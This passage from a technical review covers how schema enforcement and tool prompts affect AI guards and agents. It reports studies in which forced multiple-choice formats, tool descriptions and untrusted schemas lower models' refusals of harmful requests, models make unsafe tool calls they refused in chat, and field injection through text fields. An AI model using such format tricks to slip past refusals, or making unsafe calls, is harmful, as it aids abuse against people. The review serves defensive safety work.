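Geng and colleagues also count the opposite error, in which a tool blocks output that the schema permits. If a tool blocked the value "unsafe" by mistake, every object would be valid and every verdict would be "safe". This is unlikely because a verdict schema is so simple. An operator can rule it out by checking that the guard returns each permitted verdict on at least one test message.

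*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found that enforcement could lower the share of valid outputs. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google extracted data from 35 documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each company's enforced mode. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 to 77. Most of the drop came from a single 31-field résumé schema. The models produced valid outputs for it in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt, but in enforced mode all three services refused to compile it.

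With enforcement, accuracy rose in some tests and fell in others. On credit agreements, GPT-5 got 86.9% of the fields right with a prompt and 70.0% with enforcement, which the paper treats as a sign that enforcement harms extraction. On research papers, however, accuracy rose with enforcement from 0% to 32.3% for GPT-5 and from 6.2% to 51.0% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have replaced all six that were tested. A guard's schema is also far smaller, although one that lists detailed categories for several messages could be as large as the résumé schema.

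### Exceptions in the providers' documentation

Running out of tokens is the simplest exception. The mask prevents a model from ending an object early, so it would have kept Keeman and Keeman's compressed judge from stopping in the middle of its JSON. But it can't complete an object once generation hits the token limit, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's page both warn that the result may then be incomplete.

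JSON mode, a looser feature that enforces JSON syntax but no particular schema, can itself cause output to be cut off at the token limit. OpenAI warns that a model not told to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its parts, so each of those tokens is valid.

Refusals can override the schema. OpenAI puts them in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic marks them with a stop reason of "refusal", and the text may not match the schema. The response still returns HTTP code 200, the same success code that helped hide Claude's refusals from Menezes and colleagues. Both markers are dependable and work better than searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but a program must check them before parsing the output. They cover only refusals that the model actually makes while the schema is enforced, and the next section discusses how many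 disappear.

A schema can also cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger one, and recommends requesting a short explanation instead. This affects anyone who puts a reasoning field before the verdict.

The order of the fields may change too. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, but Anthropic moves required fields ahead of optional ones. If a developer listed an optional explanation before a required verdict, Anthropic's model would write the verdict first. Making both fields required avoids this.

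Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalization of the permitted values. The usual deviation is in the first letter of a word after a space, so "safe" and "unsafe" should be fairly reliable, but "needs review" might come back as "needs Review". A program that tests for exact equality would then fail to match any verdict. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing values.

Services also support different schema rules. OpenAI enforces a maximum on a number, such as the printer example's limit of 10 copies, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic returns an error for a schema with a maximum, but it accepts a list of permitted numbers, so a developer could list 1 to 10. The recruitment system's limit of 3,000 characters on a cover letter is harder to enforce. Anthropic rejects length limits, and Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its service doesn't enforce them. Ferguson and colleagues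 quote Google's documentation as warning that its service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

These features cannot enforce some rules. Verma's schemas, for example, required the stated number of entities to match the number listed, which can be checked only once the output is finished. A developer who enforces a schema therefore still needs to validate the output, check the stop reason and set a default verdict.

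OpenAI also warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, so it may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the fields. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set phrase in that case. For a guard, the equivalent would be a third permitted verdict such as "cannot assess". In the worked example, the 0.70 could then go to that verdict.

### Which failures enforcement removes

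A schema enforced on the guard's answer helps a program read the verdict, but it doesn't affect how the application reads the main model's tool calls, which need their own schema. The table is for a system with both schemas in place.

| Failure | With enforcement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword misreading | Closed | The verdict is the whole value of a named field. The program can compare it with each permitted value and ignore all other text. |
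| Reversed meaning of "yes" | Untouched | The schema permits both answers and doesn't determine which one the program should block. |
| Missing verdict | Reduced | The model can't omit a required field or stop early. Truncation, refusals and rejected schemas remain, and some answers that would have been unreadable become valid verdicts with little support from the model. |
| Parser disagreement | Reduced | The grammar excludes comments and trailing commas, and a fixed order of fields leaves no place for a repeated key. Parsers can still round large numbers differently, a shell still parses any command inside a string, and a guardrail can still skip content that the application uses. |
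| Field injection, if the schema has text fields | Untouched | A text field accepts an instruction as readily as any other sentence. |
| Field injection, if the schema has only numbers and fixed choices | Reduced | The output has no room for a new instruction, but injected text can still change which permitted value the model picks. |

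## What output constraints do to refusal and abstention

When software forces a model to fill in a schema, the model produces valid values in some cases where it would otherwise have given an answer the parser couldn't read. That is a loss if the answer would have been a refusal, because refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. The same is true of other abstentions, such as calling no tool when none fits or saying that a message can't be judged.

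Structured output can suppress abstention in three ways. The schema may have no value for abstaining. It may have one, but enforcing the schema may make the model less likely to output it. The model may also become less likely to refuse once its prompt contains tools, even before the software masks any tokens. Adding a refusal value to the schema fixes only the first problem, so it helps to measure the three effects separately.

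### No option to refuse

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. They asked each question in open-ended form and then as a multiple-choice question with four harmful answers and no way to decline. Judge models labelled the responses, and people settled the disagreements. A bare option letter did not count as harmful help.

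On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o gave harmful help 1.0% of the time in open form and 31.0% in multiple-choice form. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.0% to 72.3%. Across all models, the share of responses with concrete harmful detail rose from 4.7% to 53.4%. GPT-5 gave harmful help only 1.7% of the time, but it did so on up to 82.7% of a separate set of questions that it had written itself. Some of those questions may have been closer to borderline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

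No software masked tokens in this experiment, so the models could refuse in their own words, and some did. An enforced schema with the same four answers would have prevented that too.

The harmful answer choices themselves caused many of the seriously harmful responses. With the same questions but harmless choices, four models gave such responses at most 2.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% to 71.0% before. A guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has no harmful option to elaborate on, so these rates are weak evidence about guards. They are more relevant to an agent that has to pick from a list of only harmful actions.

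Chen and colleagues then added a refusal as a fifth answer to the English questions. The table shows how often each model still gave harmful help.

| Model | Four harmful answers only | Refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For five of the six models, one extra line nearly solved the problem. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, picked the refusal option only 2.0% of the time and refused in its own words another 33.3%. An enforced schema would have prevented it from refusing in its own words, and nobody knows how often it would have picked the refusal option instead.

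### An option that goes unused

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied this problem in routers, models that decide which tool, if any, should handle a request. The test used two versions of each of 200 ordinary user queries, one with the right tool among ten candidates and one with ten wrong candidates, where the correct answer was "None". Because the queries weren't harmful, the experiment measured abstention in general, not refusal on safety grounds.

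Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered every query in English and in Korean. The prompt always offered "None" as an answer and was identical in all three conditions:

- In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens of anything.
- In the one-line condition, generation stopped at the first line break.
- In the enforced condition, the model also had one line, and the software permitted only the ten tool names and "None".

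With five runs of each, there were 36,000 requests. The table shows the share of correct abstentions in each condition, then the percentage-point change from free to enforced for abstentions and for tool choices.

| Model and language | Free | One line | Enforced | Change in abstentions | Change in tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 | +20.0 |
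| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 | +62.7 |

For the smallest model in Korean, cutting the answer off after one line lowered correct abstentions by 20.0 points, and restricting the permitted tokens then raised them by 19.5. Most studies of enforcement compare only free and enforced output, which would show just the net change of half a point and make enforcement look harmless. A grammar restricts the tokens and also determines where the answer ends, so adding one may help a model that an operator already limits to one line, but could hurt a model that had been free to explain its answer.

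Compared with the one-line condition, enforcing the grammar turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer. None was a correct decision that the scoring program had rejected for its word order. Lee concludes that the grammar mostly repaired unreadable output and did not improve the models' judgement.

The accuracy figures imply that, over the same 6,000 comparisons, enforcement also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into wrong answers. Under this grammar, every wrong answer to a query with no suitable tool is the name of a tool. These errors are more serious than the ones they replaced, because a program can treat unreadable output as a parse failure and do nothing, but it will call the tool if the router writes a valid tool name.

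A grammar can make an answer less common even when it permits that answer. The invented example below shows one way this can happen when no tool fits the query.

| Answer | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no suitable tool, so None" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "None" | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| The name of one tool | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Masking cuts the model's probability of abstaining from 0.75 to 0.375, even though it makes the exact answer "None" more likely. If the software always picks the most likely token, as in Lee's experiment, the model goes from always abstaining to always naming the tool. Lee's scoring rule accepted longer answers of this kind, so the effect could explain part of the loss, although Lee didn't test it directly. In an exploratory analysis, the probability that masking removed predicted the loss only when it was above about 0.48. An operator could therefore treat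 a feasible mass below about half as a warning sign, at least until they have measured a threshold for their own model.

The grammar improved tool choices in all six rows, so an operator who tracked only overall accuracy might miss the lost abstentions. With equal numbers of queries that need a tool and queries that don't, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on average. For the smallest model in English, overall accuracy rises if less than about 37% of queries need no tool (17.0 divided by 46.5). But overall accuracy counts a wrong tool call and a missed one as equally bad, which is rarely true of tools that send money or delete files.

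These results come from small models on one set of serving software. Lee also used plain text completion instead of the developers' documented chat format. In the chat format, the same models wrote far fewer unreadable answers, so a grammar would have had less to repair. The 29.5-point loss shows that abstentions can be lost even when they are permitted, but it isn't an estimate of the loss in a large commercial model or a purpose-built guard.

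### Tools in the prompt

Lee's prompts listed the tools in every condition. Other researchers have compared prompts with and without tools while leaving the model free to refuse in ordinary text.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open-weight models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for agents (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, 2026). They kept each request the same and changed the context around it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in plain conversation and 96.3% when the prompt described it as an agent but showed no tools. It refused 39.5% when it was shown the tools but told to answer in prose, and 9.6% when it was told to use the tools.

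Refusal rates fell in all eight models from plain conversation to tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Gemma 4 12B had the smallest drop, from 93.5% to 78.0%. Showing the models the tools but asking for a prose answer accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. However, the agent prompt still contained a general instruction to write tool calls, which conflicted with the request for prose. Without that instruction, the share was 23% to 62%, so showing the tools lowered refusals even when nothing in the prompt asked the model to use them.

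The models still registered that the requests were harmful. A simple measure of harm fitted to their internal activations in conversation also separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool prompts, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same measured level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, especially if the level was low. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in guard models, which sometimes answered "safe" despite registering harmful content.

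One weakness is that the scoring method changed along with the prompt. A guard model judged the answers in the conditions without tools, while a program checked for specific tool calls in the others. This difference could explain a small gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 94.1% to 9.6%.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took only harmful requests that a model had already refused in chat, and checked whether the same model made an unsafe tool call on a matching prompt with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five models. Twenty fixed rules, rather than a judge model, decided whether a call was unsafe.

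Unsafe calls followed 10% to 52% of the refused requests. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it refused 75% of harmful requests in chat. Cohere's Command R7B had the lowest, mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

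Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts didn't mention tools, while their tool prompts asked for specific tools by name. This difference in wording may have caused some of the unsafe calls. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the request the same, and they found a drop in every model, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The format of the tool descriptions

Agents usually receive tool descriptions as JSON schemas. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested whether this format contributes to agents refusing fewer harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in a chat and 3% when the prompt also contained an agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool descriptions.

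To find out which part was responsible, Pan and colleagues fitted a measure of refusal to the model's activations in chat and checked how well it separated harmful from harmless requests as they added each part. The AUROC was 0.927 in chat, 0.891 with the role and instructions, and 0.740 after they also added the tool descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.885, while keeping the JSON and replacing the meaningful words with nonsense raised it to only 0.776. In two other models, the AUROC also recovered more with plain text than with nonsense words.

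The drop from 58% to 3% reflects the whole agent prompt, not just the JSON. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of JSON. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeKeep, in which the agent's own model first judges whether a request is unsafe, using plain-text descriptions of the tools. Requests that pass go to the agent with the original JSON. For comparison, SafeJudge works the same way but shows the judge the JSON.

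Averaged over four models, the agents refused 23.8% of harmful requests without a safeguard, 45.0% with SafeJudge and 70.6% with SafeKeep. Only GPT-5.4-mini refused more with SafeJudge than with SafeKeep. Since the two safeguards differ only in how they describe the tools to the judge, the difference in refusals is good evidence that the format of those descriptions affects safety verdicts.

SafeKeep does block more harmless requests. The average share of harmless requests handled correctly fell from about 98% without a safeguard to about 89% with SafeKeep. These figures are calculated from overall accuracy and the refusal rate, which is possible because the benchmark had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The plain-text tool descriptions also leave out data types and which fields are required, so a judge would miss any risk that only those details reveal. Still, rewriting tool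 descriptions for a guard takes little work and requires no retraining, so it seems well worth testing.

### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers have studied how structured output affects reasoning much more than how it affects refusal, and they disagree about the results. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to solve maths, science and logic problems in JSON and three other formats. In six open-weight models, asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it during generation lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the researchers only asked for the format.

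Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that commercial models also lose accuracy under format constraints when a problem is hard enough for them. On difficult maths problems, a long JSON template cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score barely changed. Detailed prose instructions asking for the same information lowered accuracy much less, so prompt length can't be the main cause.

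Most of Haiku's loss came from truncation. Nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and with a limit of 8,192 it scored 84.0%. This largely explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same model. But GPT-4o-mini's answers were never cut off, and a higher limit didn't help it. Fan suggests that keeping to the format competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. Fan didn't test grammar-based enforcement, so these results apply to requesting a format, not to masking.

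Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that a fair comparison shows enforcing an output format to be harmless or useful. They tested open-weight models with and without enforcement, using the same prompt and expected format. Enforced output matched or beat unenforced output, with gains of up to 17.4% when the grammar also ruled out answers that couldn't be right, such as text where the answer had to be a number.

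They also give a proof. Let P(Y\*) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y\* after a given piece of reasoning, and let Z_t be the feasible mass at step t along that answer. With enforcement, the probability becomes

P(Y\*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Each Z_t is at most 1, so the result can't be lower than P(Y\*). The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer. If the correct answer is a refusal and the schema has no value for one, the probability of producing it is zero.

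The proof is also consistent with Lee's lost abstentions. In the invented router example, the probability of the exact answer "None" rises from 0.15 to 0.375, as the formula predicts, but the total probability of abstaining falls because the grammar removes the other way to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer in the wrong format as wrong, which makes sense if a program needs to extract a number. But a refusal in the wrong format can still prevent a harmful action.

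The accuracy studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Lee and colleagues found that most of the accuracy loss came from the prompt, while Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and found no loss from enforcement. They still differ over whether enforcement adds a small loss of its own, which may depend on how closely the prompt matches the grammar.

None of this transfers easily to safety verdicts. The maths and logic problems all had a correct answer that the format could express, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can affect which answers are possible. The average loss of 1.6 points they found can't be used to predict how many abstentions a grammar will remove.

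The reasoning results are more relevant to a guard that always has a correct verdict available, and they are mostly reassuring. Fan found that JSON changed scores by at most 4 points on easy maths problems, and that short schemas with a field for reasoning lowered scores much less than long ones. Deciding whether an ordinary message is safe is probably closer to the easy problems, but applying a detailed policy to an ambiguous case could be closer to the hard ones. A guard trained on its format should lose less accuracy than a general-purpose model that is first given the format in a prompt.

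### A value for "cannot judge"

The simplest remedy is to add a refusal or abstention option to the schema. For an agent, this could be a "refuse" action or permission to call no tool. For a guard, it could be a third verdict, "cannot assess". The results from Chen and colleagues strongly support this remedy, since harmful help nearly vanished in five of six models. Developers also have to test whether the model uses the option, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 routers show.

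A useful test set would include cases where abstaining is the right answer and compare enforced output with free text on the same prompts. If the model abstains in free text but not under the schema, the wording of the schema's abstention value may be the cause. A model that usually begins a refusal with "I cannot" might be more likely to output `cannot_assess` than `null`. This follows from how masking works, but none of these studies tested it.

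The program still needs a default action for "cannot assess", just as it does for a parse failure. A guard that can abstain may abstain too often, so the operator needs to track how many harmless messages it returns "cannot assess" for.

Some interfaces let developers force the model to call a tool. The model then can't choose to call nothing, and it can also lose the room to reason. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of Fan's hard maths problems in free text but 10% when forced to answer through a tool call. An agent that might need to refuse shouldn't run with this setting on unless one of its tools lets it refuse.

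### Reasoning before the verdict

A model can also reason in free text first and fill in the schema afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried this with two calls, one to solve the problem and one to reformat the answer. Compared with writing the formatted answer in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Using the model's built-in reasoning mode helped in 43 but hurt in 11. Fan's version recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

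The evidence that reasoning helps models refuse is much weaker. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with and without its reasoning mode on harmful multiple-choice questions in which every answer on offer was harmful. Reasoning lowered the model's highest rate of harmful help from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese, but in English the rate was 98.3% without reasoning and 99.7% with it.

Two-step output also needs a schema that can express whatever the first step produced. If a guard's draft ends with "I can't tell whether this is safe" and the second step allows only "safe" and "unsafe", the program will receive a verdict the guard never gave. The draft and the final value can also disagree, as happened with the models that read other models' vulnerability reports. Storing both would let an operator find these disagreements, and a refusal in the draft could trigger a review whatever the final value.

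### Training on harmful and harmless examples

Chen and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 8B, the model that ignored the refusal option. They first trained it only to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, and it began to refuse harmless ones too. It had apparently learned to associate refusal with the multiple-choice format rather than the content.

They then used 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with normal answers, all in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the share of harmful responses fell from 65.0% to 0.0%. The model refused none of the 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

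This is a promising result for such a small amount of data, but with no failures in 60 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The new questions had the same format as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would refuse under a different schema or when choosing a tool. Developers who train a guard or an agent for structured output could include matched pairs in each format they plan to use, and keep one format out of training to see whether refusals carry over to it.

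### Control over schemas

All these remedies assume that a trusted developer writes the schema. Researchers have found that a schema from an untrusted party can lead a model to produce harmful output, so a system needs to check the schema like any other input.

An operator can easily protect a guard's schema by keeping it in the application's own configuration, where users can't change it. This is harder for a service that lets customers send their own schemas, or an agent that loads tool descriptions from outside servers. Such systems can restrict users to approved schemas, or have a guard check the names, descriptions and permitted values along with the message. An approved list is more dependable, because a guard could misclassify a schema just as it could a message, but it removes flexibility that some customers pay for.

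Trusted schemas need review as well. A developer tidying a list of permitted values might delete "refuse" because it rarely appears in the logs. The parser would report no error, since the output would still be valid. An automated test would catch the mistake if it sent a few harmful requests after every schema change and failed unless the model refused them.
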